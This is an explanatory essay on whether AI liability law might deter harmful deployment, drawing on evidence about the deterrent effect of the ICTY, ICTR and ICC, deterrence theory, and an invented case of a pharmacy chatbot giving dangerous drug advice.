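# Do liability regimes deter harmful AI deployment? Evidence from international criminal courts

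## International criminal courts and AI liability: the background

International criminal courts are set up jointly by states to try individuals for genocide, war crimes and other mass abuses. AI liability law holds companies, or people who work in them, responsible for harm that an AI system causes, usually by making them pay money and in rare cases by sending them to prison. Supporters of both say that the law deters harmful acts by making people fear the penalty, as well as punishing wrongdoers or compensating victims. Political scientists have tested that claim for the courts, but AI liability law is new and judges have decided few cases.

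### The three courts

After the Second World War, the Allies tried German and Japanese leaders at Nuremberg and Tokyo. No international war crimes tribunal followed for more than forty years. Then, on 25 May 1993, during the wars in Croatia and in Bosnia and Herzegovina, the UN Security Council founded the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY). The ICTY described its aims as trying those most responsible, doing justice to victims and deterring future crimes. Unlike the Nuremberg defendants, who were tried after their defeat, many of the commanders the ICTY hoped to influence were still fighting.

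The tribunal tried genocide, crimes against humanity, grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions (the treaties that protect prisoners, the wounded and civilians in wartime) and other violations of the laws of war. It issued its first indictment in November 1994, against the commander of a prison camp. In May 1999 it indicted Slobodan Milošević, then president of Yugoslavia, the first sitting head of state charged by an international court. *20 Years of International Justice*, the tribunal's timeline, lists 161 people indicted. The tribunal closed at the end of 2017.

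The Security Council created a sister court, the International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda (ICTR), to deal with the genocide of 1994. It sat in Arusha, Tanzania, and covered only crimes committed that year. It was the first international tribunal to deliver verdicts for genocide. Of the 93 people it indicted, 61 had been sentenced and 14 acquitted by March 2021, according to *Key figures of ICTR cases* (2021) from the IRMCT, the body that took over the two tribunals' remaining work. The killing in Rwanda had ended before the tribunal existed, so it could only have deterred other people in later conflicts.

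Both tribunals had a fixed territory and a limited life. The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague is permanent. In July 1998, 120 states adopted its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, which took effect on 1 July 2002, and the court cannot try anything that happened before that date. It has 125 member states today. It tries four crimes:

- genocide, meaning killing and certain other acts intended to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group;
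- crimes against humanity, meaning acts such as murder, torture or deportation within a widespread or systematic attack on civilians;
- war crimes, such as deliberate attacks on civilians or the use of child soldiers;
- aggression, meaning one state's use of armed force against another, which the court has been able to try since July 2018.

None of the three courts could put a state, an army or a company on trial. Article 25 of the ICC's *Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court* (2021) gives the court jurisdiction over "natural persons" only, and Article 27 removes any exemption for heads of state and other officials. Defendants need not have killed anyone themselves. Under Article 28, a military commander is guilty of crimes by troops under his control if he knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The prosecutor's policy,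 set out in the court's booklet *Understanding the International Criminal Court*, is to concentrate on those who bear the greatest responsibility, so the number of defendants is deliberately small.

The courts also have no police. The ICC relies on governments to arrest suspects, hand them over, freeze their assets and imprison them after conviction. The ICTY did too, even though the Security Council had obliged every state to cooperate with it. According to the ICTY's *Investigations*, "cooperation has not always been forthcoming." The ICTY first indicted Ratko Mladić, the Bosnian Serb army commander, in July 1995, but police did not arrest him until May 2011.

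### From ratification to sentence

An ICC case goes through several steps, and studies of deterrence measure the effects of different steps. The case of Rodrigo Duterte, former president of the Philippines, shows most of these steps in order.

The first step is *ratification*, when a state joins the Rome Statute and accepts that the court may try crimes committed on its territory or by its nationals from then on. Nobody is under suspicion yet. The Philippines was a member from November 2011 to March 2019, and the charges against Duterte cover exactly that period.

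A *referral* brings a "situation", usually a whole conflict or country, to the prosecutor's attention. Any member state can refer a situation, including its own, as Uganda, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and the Central African Republic did in the court's early years. The Security Council can refer a situation even in a country that never joined the court, as it did for Darfur in Sudan and for Libya. The prosecutor can also act without a referral, as in the Philippine case, but then needs a panel of judges' permission to investigate.

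In the *preliminary examination*, the prosecutor's office decides whether an investigation is justified. It considers whether there is enough evidence of crimes within the court's jurisdiction, whether they are grave enough and whether national courts are already dealing with them. The office opened its examination of the killings in Duterte's "war on drugs" in February 2018. The Philippine government gave notice a month later that it would leave the court, according to VERA Files' *ICC affirms jurisdiction over Duterte case*. The ICC keeps jurisdiction over crimes committed while a state was a member, so the withdrawal did not end the examination.

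In the next stage, the *investigation*, the prosecutor's staff must gather evidence both for and against the suspect. On 24 May 2021 the prosecution asked for permission to investigate in the Philippines, and the judges gave it on 15 September, according to the ICC's *Decision on the confirmation of charges against Mr Rodrigo Duterte* (2026).

An *arrest warrant* directs the threat of punishment at a named person. Judges issue it at the prosecutor's request, or they can issue a summons instead if they expect the suspect to come voluntarily. To enforce a warrant, the court depends on a government to arrest and surrender the suspect. Philippine authorities arrested Duterte in March 2025, after he had left office, and surrendered him to the court on 12 March.

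At the *confirmation of charges*, a panel of judges decides whether the evidence is strong enough for a trial. On 23 April 2026 the judges confirmed three charges of murder and attempted murder as crimes against humanity against Duterte, some from his time as a city mayor and some from his presidency. He denies authorising unlawful killings.

The trial takes place before three other judges, who can convict only if they are sure of guilt beyond reasonable doubt. It cannot begin until the accused is before the court. Duterte's trial opened on 30 November 2026. ABC News' *Ex-Philippine President Duterte's trial opens at International Criminal Court* (2026) reports that prosecutors plan to call between 70 and 100 witnesses. The court can sentence a convicted person to up to 30 years in prison or, in exceptional cases, to life, but not to death. Either side may appeal to a bench of five judges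 who took no part in the verdict. The court can also order reparations for victims.

Researchers have concentrated on the early part of this sequence. Just Security's *International Criminal Court Intervention in Civil Wars*, a survey of the field by a political scientist, describes studies of ratification, preliminary examinations, investigations and warrants. Convictions are probably too rare for comparisons across countries. A study of ratification measures how the remote possibility of prosecution affects everyone in a country, whereas a study of warrants measures what happens once particular leaders know that the court wants them. The two can therefore reach different answers without either being wrong.

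### Complementarity

Under the rule of complementarity, the ICC takes a case only where national courts are unwilling or unable to deal with it genuinely. Under Article 17 of the Rome Statute, a state is unwilling if its proceedings serve to shield the suspect, are delayed in a way that is inconsistent with seeking justice, or lack independence. It is unable if its judicial system has collapsed so far that it cannot obtain the accused or the evidence. Within a month of learning that the prosecutor is opening an investigation, a state can also reply that it is investigating the same acts itself. The prosecutor must then defer to the state unless the judges decide otherwise.

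The ICTY worked the other way round. It shared jurisdiction with national courts but could take a case away from them at any stage.

Complementarity makes the ICC's effect hard to measure. Suppose a government starts prosecuting its own soldiers to keep the ICC out, and massacres then become rarer. The soldiers fear prosecution at home, which might never have happened without the ICC. To capture this effect, a study would have to count domestic trials as well as ICC cases and determine whether the ICC prompted those trials.

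### The kinds of liability an AI company can face

An AI system usually reaches the public through at least two organisations, including a developer that builds the model and a deployer that uses it in a product or service. The deployer may be a customer of the developer, or one company may do both. Either can face several kinds of liability, and an invented case shows how these differ. The legal rules below are broadly those of the United States.

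A developer called Arden builds a general-purpose chatbot. Before release, its engineers find that the chatbot sometimes gives wrong answers about which medicines are safe to combine, and they record this in a test report. A vice-president approves the release anyway. Millbrook, a pharmacy chain, deploys the chatbot on its website to answer customers' questions, and drops a plan to have pharmacists check the answers to save money. A customer who takes a blood thinner asks whether he can add ibuprofen for his back. The chatbot answers yes. He bleeds internally and spends three weeks in hospital.

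**Negligence** is the usual basis for a claim. To win compensation, the customer must show that Arden or Millbrook failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused his injury. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, point out that this duty already applies to AI developers without any new statute, and that courts treat a company's failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence against it. Arden's test report would badly damage its defence because it makes the danger foreseeable. Arden would reply that Millbrook removed the pharmacists. The customer is in a better position than many victims because he has his chat log. If a criminal uses AI to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved.

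**Product liability** depends on whether the chatbot was defectively designed or lacked an adequate warning, rather than on the company's conduct. The customer must first persuade the court that a chatbot is a product. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, the few courts that had considered this question for software by May 2024 had mostly decided that it was not a product, except where it was part of a physical object. They also warn against the common practice of calling product liability "strict", because in many states it is a mixture, parts of which come close to a test of whether the maker was careful.

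Under full **strict liability**, the customer would need to prove only that the chatbot caused his injury, and Arden would have to pay even if its testing had been faultless. Courts apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a town. To decide whether an activity qualifies, they consider how large the risk is, how far care can reduce it, how common the activity is and how much good it does. A pharmacy chatbot would almost certainly not qualify. Van der Merwe and colleagues think a model able to carry out cyberattacks on its own could conceivably do so, but they add that judges are reluctant to extend the rule to new activities.

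**Regulatory fines** punish the breach of an existing rule. Suppose a law required developers to report known medical faults to a regulator, and Arden did not report one. Arden would owe the fine even if no customer had ever taken the ibuprofen. The money would go to the state, not to the man in hospital, although he could use the breach as powerful evidence in his own negligence claim.

**Corporate crime** requires a prosecutor and an offence. Suppose Arden did send the regulator its test report, but an employee first deleted the pages on medicines. American federal law generally holds a company guilty of a crime that an employee commits in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. Arden could then face a criminal fine and a period of court supervision, but not prison.

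**Personal crime** reaches the individual. If the vice-president ordered the deletion, a prosecutor could charge her, and she could go to prison. The prosecutor would ordinarily have to prove what she herself did and knew. Approving a release that turned out badly would seldom be enough. (An executive can also be personally liable in a civil court and owe damages from her own pocket, but her employer or its insurer often pays.)

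Of these forms of liability, only personal criminal liability has a counterpart at the International Criminal Court (ICC). The ICC can order a convicted person to compensate victims, but it cannot fine or convict the organisation they led.

### Why anyone compares them

The case for comparing AI liability with international criminal courts is that both deal with a few powerful defendants and reach them only after the harm, often long after. Van der Merwe and colleagues write about a handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, while the ICC's prosecutor pursues a handful of political and military leaders. Such defendants have money, lawyers and political connections. The ICC has taken close to nine years to get from a preliminary examination to the opening of Duterte's trial, and van der Merwe and colleagues note that a civil claim can take several years or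 even decades to reach a final judgment.

The other reason to study these courts is practical. International prosecutors have issued indictments since 1994 in some countries but not in others, and over the same period researchers have counted how many civilians armies and rebel groups killed. This gives about thirty years of evidence on whether behaviour changed when the threat of prosecution appeared. AI liability has no comparable record, and legislators have to decide on it now.

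International criminal courts provide evidence about defendants powerful enough to resist the law itself, as some people worry the largest AI developers may be, though securities fraud and workplace safety cases might seem a closer fit because they involve executives and companies rather than military commanders. The comparison with international courts is limited because commanders who order a massacre generally want to kill the victims, whereas nobody at Arden or Millbrook wanted to hurt the customer.

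## What deterrence means and what it is confused with

The vice-president at Arden chose to release a chatbot with a known fault, though she did not want to hurt anyone. Deterrence means that someone facing a choice like hers refrains from the harmful act because they fear the penalty. The person must therefore have been tempted and have held back out of fear. That motive is very hard to establish, because people rarely record the crimes they decided against.

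Politicians occasionally say publicly that fear of a court influenced a decision. *International Punishment, Expression, and Atrocity Prevention* (Dancy 2024) reports that in 2019 Israel's foreign minister confirmed that the prime minister had avoided demolishing Khan al-Ahmar, a Bedouin village, for fear of drawing the ICC's prosecutor in further. This is about as close to a pure case of deterrence as the literature offers, and even here the court may have been a convenient excuse.

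### Other ways that harm stops

A prisoner cannot rob a bank, even if prison does not frighten him. Criminologists call this effect incapacitation. In *Deterrence*, a review of research on ordinary crime, Nagin explains that many studies of American states confused it with deterrence, because they compared crime with imprisonment, which does not show whether prison scared offenders or only removed them. A judge who ordered Arden to switch off its chatbot would incapacitate Arden in much the same sense.

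Compellence means forcing an end to something already under way, usually a war. Dancy distinguished it from deterrence in an earlier article, *Searching for Deterrence at the International Criminal Court*. The ICC could fail to end a war and still deter crimes within it, since a general might fight on for years while ordering his troops to spare villages. The Rome Statute bans particular ways of fighting but, apart from the crime of aggression, does not ban war itself.

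People also refrain from acts because they believe them wrong, and a trial may help to persuade them. Dancy calls this communication of norms "expression" and argues that prison sentences work mainly through it. Ratko Mladić and other suspects from the Yugoslav wars started to worry about the ICTY around 1997, when arrest operations became common, but most convictions came only from the mid-2000s. Dancy thinks that by then a sentence could add little to anyone's estimate of the risk. He also cites Slobodan Praljak, a Bosnian Croat general who drank poison in the courtroom in 2017 after the judges upheld his 20-year sentence. The suicide is good evidence that the condemnation mattered to Praljak, but not that it changed anyone else's conduct. Expression is also harder to separate from deterrence than Dancy's argument requires, because onlookers learn about their own risk when they see that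 an arrest can end in a conviction.

Prevention covers all of these and more. Dancy's examples from ordinary crime include removing lead paint and giving children school lunches, neither of which threatens anybody. A pharmacist who checks a chatbot's answers also prevents harm. The difference between prevention and deterrence matters when judging the courts. States promise in the preamble to the Rome Statute to contribute to the *prevention* of crimes, but the preamble does not mention deterrence. The ICTY's founding statute does not mention it either, although the tribunal's first annual report described the tribunal as a "powerful deterrent".

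### Who is afraid, and of what

Dancy divides deterrence by audience:

- *Specific* deterrence keeps people who have already suffered punishment from offending again.
- *Targeted* deterrence works on a high-risk group, such as the armed groups in a region at war.
- *General* deterrence works on anyone who might ever offend.

If Arden paid the injured customer and tested its next model more thoroughly as a result, that would be specific deterrence. It would be targeted deterrence if Arden's payment led other makers of medical chatbots to test more thoroughly, and general deterrence if it led a bank planning its first chatbot to do so.

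Other writers, including Dutton and Alleblas in *Unpacking the Deterrent Effect of the International Criminal Court*, use only the specific and general categories. In his statistical analysis, Dancy uses "specific" more broadly, to cover any effect inside a country where a court is active, even though most fighters there have never stood trial.

Specific deterrence in the strict sense has a poor record. Nagin and two co-authors concluded that prison either makes no difference to reoffending or slightly increases it, compared with punishments such as probation. The National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Justice Department, suggests that one reason is that prisons can be schools for crime. That explanation does not obviously apply to a company that pays a fine.

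Penalties also differ in where they come from. Jo and Simmons (2016), in *Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocity?*, define prosecutorial deterrence as holding back for fear of trial and official punishment. One of their examples is Vicente Castaño, a Colombian paramilitary leader whose fear of the ICC reportedly contributed to his decision to demobilise. Social deterrence is holding back for fear of penalties outside the law. Jo and Simmons give the example of a convicted criminal who cannot find work because employers do not want to hire criminals, even though no law forbids it. Governments that depend on foreign aid have more to lose from such penalties, as do rebels who want their own state and need other states to recognise it.

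Legal and social deterrence can reinforce each other. An ICC investigation may prompt donors or local campaigners to act, and campaigners may then supply evidence for a trial. But social pressure does not always favour restraint. Buitelaar (2015) points out in *The ICC and the Prevention of Atrocities* that in a street gang or a genocidal movement, a member's peers may approve of killing. Their approval can counteract the ICC's disapproval.

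### Some hard cases

Suppose a commander has spent a year massacring a rival community to drive it out of a valley. The last families flee, and he stops killing because he has nothing left to gain from it. If the ICC happened to open an investigation a month earlier, a researcher who counts deaths will see a sharp fall just after the court stepped in, even though the threat of prosecution didn't cause it.

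Now suppose the commander is still fighting and does fear the court, so he hands the killing over to a militia to keep his name off the orders. Buitelaar describes this as a common practice that makes calculating offenders surprisingly hard to deter, because they respond to risk by hiding better. The threat has changed the commander's behaviour without saving any of the villagers. Arden could similarly tell its engineers to stop writing test reports that a court might see.

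A company that withdraws a chatbot because its customers left is harder to classify. Losing customers to a cheaper rival is ordinary commerce, but if they left because a newspaper reported that the chatbot had put a man in hospital, the company has suffered a social penalty for harm. Withdrawing the product to stop further losses from that penalty is closer to compellence, because the harmful practice was already under way. Strictly speaking, social deterrence occurs when managers at a rival developer read the same newspaper and delay their own chatbot for more testing. Liability law contributes to this deterrence only if a lawsuit, or the fear of one, helped bring the story out.

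### Becker's model

Economists usually reason about deterrence with a model from Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), an article that first appeared in 1968. A would-be offender compares what the crime would bring him with the chance of punishment multiplied by its severity. Jo and Simmons fit both legal and social costs into this framework. With a discount for delay as well, the threat deters an act when

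G < (p × S) / (1 + r)^t + C

where G is the gain from the act, p the probability of punishment, S the severity of the sanction, r the yearly rate at which the offender discounts the future, t the delay in years and C the expected social cost.

For someone facing an international court, p is the product of four probabilities, each conditional on the one before. Investigators have to detect the crime and connect it to him, the prosecutor has to select him from among many suspects, a government has to arrest him, and the judges have to convict him. In an invented example, a commander would gain 10 from a massacre and lose 100 if punished. The probability is 0.8 for detection, 0.1 for selection, 0.4 for arrest and 0.7 for conviction. Their product is 0.0224, so the expected sanction is 2.24. If punishment would come ten years later and he discounts at 10% a year, the expected sanction falls to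 0.86 in present value. That is less than his gain of 10, so he goes ahead if he faces no social penalty.

| Change | Chance of punishment | Delay | Expected cost | Deters a gain of 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0224 | 10 years | 0.86 | No |
| Arrest doubled to 0.8 | 0.0448 | 10 years | 1.73 | No |
| Delay cut | 0.0224 | 2 years | 1.85 | No |
| Arrest doubled and delay cut | 0.0448 | 2 years | 3.70 | No |
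| The same, with selection raised to 0.5 | 0.224 | 2 years | 18.5 | Yes |

Because the chances multiply, a low chance at one stage offsets much of the gain from raising the others. The chance of detection is 0.8 and can rise by only a quarter, whereas the chance of selection is 0.1 and could in principle rise tenfold. But even if the prosecutor pursued every detected offender and nothing else changed, the expected cost would be 8.6, still short of 10.

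Social costs can deter better than prosecution because they depend on fewer steps. Suppose foreign donors cut the commander off within a year of any massacre that comes to light, whether or not a court ever charges him, and that this costs him 15. The chance of losing the donors is then 0.8 and the discounted cost is 10.9, which is enough to deter him without the court, although losing the donors hurts him far less than prison would.

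Deterrence depends on how likely and how severe the offender believes punishment will be. According to Buitelaar, people generally judge the real chance and severity badly, and they revise their beliefs by noticing how often they and their peers have escaped punishment. More arrests therefore deter potential offenders only once they hear about them. Sometimes a leader warns his own subordinates. Dancy reports that in 2002 the Afghan warlord Abdul Rashid Dostum called his ninety commanders together to explain that the ICC might one day prosecute them.

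### Certainty and severity

In the formula, multiplying either the sanction or the chance of punishment by ten raises the expected sanction from 0.86 to 8.6. Research on ordinary crime does not support treating the two as equivalent.

Harsher penalties have usually done little to reduce crime. Florida tries offenders in much tougher adult courts from age 18, but Lee and McCrary found only a tiny and statistically insignificant drop in offending at that age, in a study that Nagin rates highly. In Richmond, Virginia, prosecutors took gun cases against people with felony records to the federal courts, which imposed far longer sentences, with no apparent effect on gun crime. California's "three strikes" law is the partial exception. People with two qualifying convictions risked 25 years or more for a third, and police arrested them about 20% less often than comparable offenders with only one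 such conviction. *Deterrence* (2013), Nagin's earlier review for economists, likewise found at most a modest effect from lengthening sentences that were already long.

A greater chance of getting caught has deterred crime more reliably. When German occupiers arrested Denmark's entire police force in September 1944, street robbery rose sharply. Sherman and Weisburd ran a randomised experiment in which police roughly doubled their patrols at some high-crime spots and not at others, and calls about crime fell by 6% to 13%. Nagin concludes from such studies that the certainty of *apprehension* deters crime, rather than the certainty of punishment as a whole. There is almost no evidence on the effect of raising the chance of conviction or prison after an arrest, which the formula treats as equally useful. But being caught does have to lead to something unpleasant. In another randomised trial,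 people who owed court fines paid them when they otherwise faced imminent jail, even for a short time.

Writing later for the research company NSI (2024), Tyler also ranks the likelihood of punishment as the strongest deterrent, followed by its speed and then its severity. The effect of certainty may still be small. Buitelaar cites a textbook judgement that the effect of *perceived* certainty is "modest to negligible". Most of the strong evidence also concerns crimes that a visible police officer can interrupt. Fraud rose much less than robbery in Denmark, and a decision to release a faulty product surely has more in common with fraud.

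Becker explained the greater effect of certainty by concluding that offenders must enjoy risk, because in his model people who dislike risk respond more to severity. There are simpler explanations. A long sentence is spread over time, so a person who discounts the future at 10% a year finds twenty years in prison only about 39% worse than ten, while doubling the chance of prison doubles the expected punishment. Nagin adds that friends, relatives and employers may turn against someone on arrest, whatever the eventual sentence. Much of C in the formula would then arrive early and would not grow when legislators lengthen sentences.

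Nagin is more doubtful that swifter punishment deters better. Anyone would rather pay a fine later, but a person facing prison may reasonably want to get it over with. The assumption that delay weakens deterrence is therefore better supported for fines than for imprisonment.

### Leaders with the most to gain

The example so far has kept the offender's gain fixed at 10. Cronin-Furman (2013), in *Managing expectations*, argues that the ICC has difficulty deterring atrocities partly because of what offenders stand to gain. Motives for mass atrocities vary, and they affect how much the fear of trial can deter. The ICC's sanctions are neither certain nor severe by ordinary standards, and the court aims them at people with powerful incentives to offend. She concludes that the ICC's choice of defendants is badly suited to deterrence.

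Buitelaar says that the court has less effect on a leader who believes the crime is necessary. Leaders often order atrocities to win or keep power, and many of them expect to be killed if they lose it. For a president in that position, the gain from a massacre might be 50 or 500 rather than 10, and even the 18.5 in the last row of the table would not stop him. Later work by Broache and Cronin-Furman, as summarised in Peace Science Digest's *Identifying the Most Effective Form of Intervention to Mitigate Mass Atrocities*, also found that motives affect which outside interventions help, depending on whether the killers are targeting an ethnic group or political opponents.

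The argument seems right about leaders who see no other way to survive, and less convincing about tactical killing in general. Lengthening the ICC's sentences would probably do little, if Nagin is right about severity. But leaders who plan a massacre are at least weighing the consequences, which a drunken or terrified soldier may not be. Tactical killing also has alternatives. A general who kills villagers to clear a road gains only the massacre's advantage over the next best way of getting his trucks through. If there is another road, that advantage may be small, and a modest threat could be enough to deter him.

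## What comparisons across countries found

Deterred crimes leave no record, so researchers compare death tolls instead. They count the civilians that governments and rebels killed in each country each year, and check whether the totals are lower where the ICC could prosecute the killers or had already started to. Each observation, such as Colombia in 2003, is called a country-year.

Jo and Simmons describe their study as the first systematic comparison to cover both governments and rebels. They studied the 101 countries that had at least one civil war since 1945, because mass killing was a real possibility there. By 2011, 52 of these countries had ratified the Rome Statute and 49 had not. The data cover 1989 to 2011, thirteen years before the court opened and ten after. They also followed 264 rebel groups, but only while each group was fighting, an average of 4.5 years.

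They measured one-sided violence, the deliberate killing of civilians, using figures that the Uppsala conflict database compiles from media reports. These figures exclude civilians who die in crossfire. Governments in the sample killed an average of 34 civilians a year excluding Rwanda in 1994, and 230 including it. Rebel groups killed an average of 83. Governments killed civilians in only about 27% of civil war years and 3% of other years, or roughly one country-year in ten overall, so nearly all the information about what makes governments kill comes from a couple of hundred country-years.

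### Governments

Jo and Simmons tested three ways the threat of trial might grow. A state could ratify the Rome Statute. The ICC's prosecutor could become more active, which they measured by the average count of preliminary examinations, investigations and arrest warrants over the previous three years. A state could also write the ICC's crimes into its own criminal law, which they scored from 0 (no such law) to 3 (a substantial reform).

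The results are incidence-rate ratios. Each ratio is the number of deaths expected when a factor is present divided by the number expected when it is absent, with everything else in the model held equal. A ratio of 1 means no difference, 0.5 means half as many deaths and 2 means twice as many. The model estimates a coefficient *b* for each factor, and the ratio is *e* to the power *b*. For ratification, *b* is −0.632, so the ratio is 0.531.

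The table applies the ratios to an imaginary government that would otherwise have killed 100 civilians in a year. The ranges follow from the standard errors in the article.

| Change | Ratio | Deaths instead of 100 | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state ratifies | 0.531 | 53 | 32 to 89 |
| The ICC takes one more action a year | 0.570 | 57 | 38 to 86 |
| Domestic law moves up one step on the scale | 0.61 | 61 | 40 to 93 |

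The ratios multiply, so a state that moved up two steps would go from 100 deaths to about 38. The number of deaths avoided also depends on the starting number. Ratification would take a government from 1,000 deaths to 531, or from 10 to about 5, and would have no effect on the count for a government that kills nobody.

These are large effects, but the ranges are very wide. Ratification might have spared anywhere from 11 to 68 people in every hundred. When Jo and Simmons put all three factors into one model, the ratios were 0.62 for ratification, 0.59 for ICC actions and 0.67 for domestic law. Only the result for ICC actions was still significant at the usual 5% level, meaning that a pattern this strong would turn up by chance less than one time in twenty. By comparison, an ongoing civil war multiplied government killing by about nine in the same models. Whether the country was a democracy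 made no clear difference, which surprised Jo and Simmons.

The result for ICC actions also needs caution. Jo and Simmons intended the count as a signal to leaders everywhere, and it appears to have the same value for every country in a given year. Anything else that changed worldwide as the prosecutor became busier could therefore produce the same pattern. Jo and Simmons tried to guard against this by adding markers for individual years and for the period after the court opened.

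### National law and national trials

Complementarity gives states a reason to reform their criminal law, because a state can claim a case for its own courts more credibly if its law defines the crime (Jo, Radtke and Simmons, *Assessing the International Criminal Court*, 2018). Jo and Simmons found that ratification predicted such reforms far better than democracy or the rule of law did. Part of the benefit of joining the ICC therefore probably comes through domestic law, which would explain why the estimated effect of ratification is smaller when the same model includes domestic law.

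In *Unintended Positive Complementarity*, Dancy and Montal (2017) counted prosecutions in African countries rather than laws passed. They included only cases against agents of the state, such as soldiers or police officers, for human rights violations, so treason trials were excluded. They found that these prosecutions became more frequent after the ICC opened a formal investigation in the country, and they found much the same pattern in a worldwide sample. According to an article on openDemocracy, the increase was in cases against low-level agents.

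Dancy and Montal think that once an investigation is open, the government wants to look willing to prosecute, and lawyers and campaigners take the chance to bring cases. The defendants in those cases need not be connected to the ICC's own case. Preliminary examinations play a smaller role in their theory because they put less pressure on a government to prove it is willing. Many of these countries had no law against crimes against humanity when the abuses took place, so new charges of that kind would have been retroactive.

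In Becker's formula, more trials at home raise the chance of punishment for an ordinary soldier, and no foreign police force has to arrest him. They do much less to deter the general who gave the order. A government could also prosecute a few corporals just to appear cooperative, and the count of prosecutions would still rise. More trials at home are good evidence that the ICC changes what national prosecutors do, but weaker evidence that it saves lives.

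### Aid donors and human rights groups

Jo and Simmons expected the threat to work best on governments with something else to lose. They measured pressure from donors by combining the economic aid a country received with its coverage in the *New York Times*, because donors are more likely to react to abuses that make the news. More aid on its own made no clear difference to killing. Among states that had ratified, more aid pressure went with less killing.

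The article's coefficients imply that where the aid measure is 0, ratification multiplies government killing by about 1.1, which is statistically no different from having no effect. Where the measure is 10, ratification multiplies killing by 0.53, and where it is 20, by 0.25. Ratification seems to have done little to restrain governments that donors could not punish.

The pattern is similar for human rights organisations. In states that had ratified, each additional organisation was associated with 3 to 6 fewer civilian deaths a year, while in other states the association was close to zero. This difference is statistically significant only at the 10% level. Consistent with the pattern, Dancy's earlier work on internet data found that searches for "human rights" jump in a country when the ICC investigates there, which would give campaigners a larger audience.

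Jo and Simmons call this social deterrence, but they acknowledge that human rights groups also raise the risk of a trial, and they did not try to separate the two effects. The aid result fits their prediction and would be clearer evidence of social deterrence, since a donor who stops paying does not put anyone in prison. But the data are thin. Their aid figures come from a source that ends in 2004, only two years after the court opened, and they filled gaps in their data with statistical estimates. Donors may also favour governments that are already reforming.

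### Rebels and the 2017 correction

The original article reported that rebel groups ignored ratification and domestic law but responded to ICC actions. The ratio was 0.83, meaning a group that would otherwise have killed 100 civilians killed 83. Jo and Simmons wrote for general readers on OpenGlobalRights, a human rights website, that rebels seemed to be strongly deterred once investigations began.

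Political scientist Michael Broache later discovered that the rebel data contained duplicate observations. Duplicates make a sample look larger than it is, which can make a chance pattern appear statistically significant. Jo and Simmons published a correction in 2017, in which the effect of ICC actions on rebels remained but was only marginally significant. They also found that ratification may be associated with more killing by rebels, whereas they had originally found no effect. The results for governments did not change because they did not use the faulty data.

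The possible increase in violence after ratification is unexpected if the threat of trial restrains armed groups. The threat may provoke them instead. Or governments may join the ICC when a rebellion is getting worse, hoping that the court will prosecute the rebels, in which case the violence led to ratification. Jo and Simmons mention that some governments have ratified for this reason.

They had more hope for separatists, who need recognition. Separatist groups killed about half as many civilians as other rebels over the whole period, but there is little evidence that the ICC widened this gap. The original article described the extra restraint of well-disciplined separatists after 2002 as "weakly significant", but neither its own table nor the corrected figures mark the result as significant. The best predictors of rebel killing were how strong the group was compared with the government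 and how many civilians the government was killing. It would be premature to conclude that courts restrain governments and not rebels, because McAllister's study of African civil wars found the reverse.

### Investigations and sentences

Jo and Simmons's data end before the ICC had convicted anyone. Dancy's statistical analysis covers all countries from 1989 to 2020, including those with no past civil war, for a total of 5,409 country-years. He compared each country only with itself in other years. His estimates are numbers of deaths rather than ratios.

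When a country was under ICC investigation, about 370 fewer people died there per year from one-sided violence, other things being equal. The start of trials against a country's nationals was also associated with fewer deaths. Ratification and preliminary examinations made no clear difference. When the ICTY or another temporary tribunal had jurisdiction, about 165 more people died per year. Dancy connects this with the common criticism that the ICTY failed to prevent the Srebrenica massacre. The main reason is surely that the UN sets up tribunals where people are already committing massacres.

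Dancy also tested whether punishment in one country restrains people in another. For a regional comparison, he gave each country the combined figures for its region, so Burundi's score includes trials of defendants from anywhere in Africa. For a global comparison, he gave every country the same worldwide figures. He scored each prison sentence from 1 (under a year) to 6 (life) and added up the scores over time.

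| What Dancy measured | Within the country | Across the region | Worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICC investigations | Fewer deaths | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Trials begun so far | Fewer deaths | No clear effect | More deaths |
| Sentences so far | Fewer deaths | Fewer deaths | Fewer deaths |

He concludes that international courts deter people only in the countries where they are active, and that sentences have a wider effect because they express condemnation. It is believable that the courts don't deter people elsewhere, since a militia leader in Asia has little reason to think his own risk of arrest has changed because the ICC is investigating in Mali. The other results are harder to accept as they stand.

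The estimated reduction of 370 deaths is seven times the average toll for a country-year, which must therefore be about 53. Most countries have fewer than 370 deaths a year, so the estimate has to come from the few places where hundreds or thousands of people have been killed in a year, and it may depend on a handful of extreme years. Suppose a country has nine years with 100 deaths and one with 4,100, an average of 500. The ICC then opens an investigation, and 130 people are killed in each of the next ten years. The average has fallen by 370, although the typical year has become worse. Dancy left Rwanda in 1994 out of his analysis because the genocide would have dominated the results. Smaller outliers can distort them in the same way, though less severely.

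The timing of investigations also distorts these comparisons. The ICC's prosecutor tends to open an investigation after an especially violent period, and violence usually falls after such periods whether or not the prosecutor investigates. In Kenya, the killings that followed the December 2007 election ended within about two months, but the ICC's investigation began in 2010. A comparison of Kenya's years would therefore count the killings as occurring without an investigation and some of the later calm as occurring under one.

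The worldwide result for sentences has a different weakness. Every country has the same score in a given year, so the 5,409 observations contain only 32 different scores. The score is also a running total, so it can only go up. Anything that gradually reduced killing over those three decades, such as the spread of peacekeeping or the end of particular wars, would correlate with it just as well. The trial measure has the same defect, and the two totals rise together. Putting two such series in one model can easily produce large, opposite estimates, as it did here. Each unit of Dancy's trial measure went with about 65 more deaths, and each unit of his sentence measure with about 58 fewer. It is hard to see why opening trials would increase deaths around the world and finishing them would prevent about as many.

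This objection applies less to the link between sentences and fewer deaths within a single country, but that link has another obvious explanation. If sentences come too late to deter, as Dancy argues, we should expect killing to be low by the time judges pass them.

Cacciatori and Kivimäki (2025), in *The International Criminal Court and Organised Violence*, studied all 15 ICC operations and found that deaths from organised violence fell when the ICC investigated, by about as much in the long term as in the short term. Their *Dataset on the association between ICC operations and the number of fatalities* (2025) records, for each month from January 1998 to December 2020, the number of deaths and whether the ICC was investigating, UN peacekeepers were present, or a permanent member of the Security Council was running a military operation in the country.

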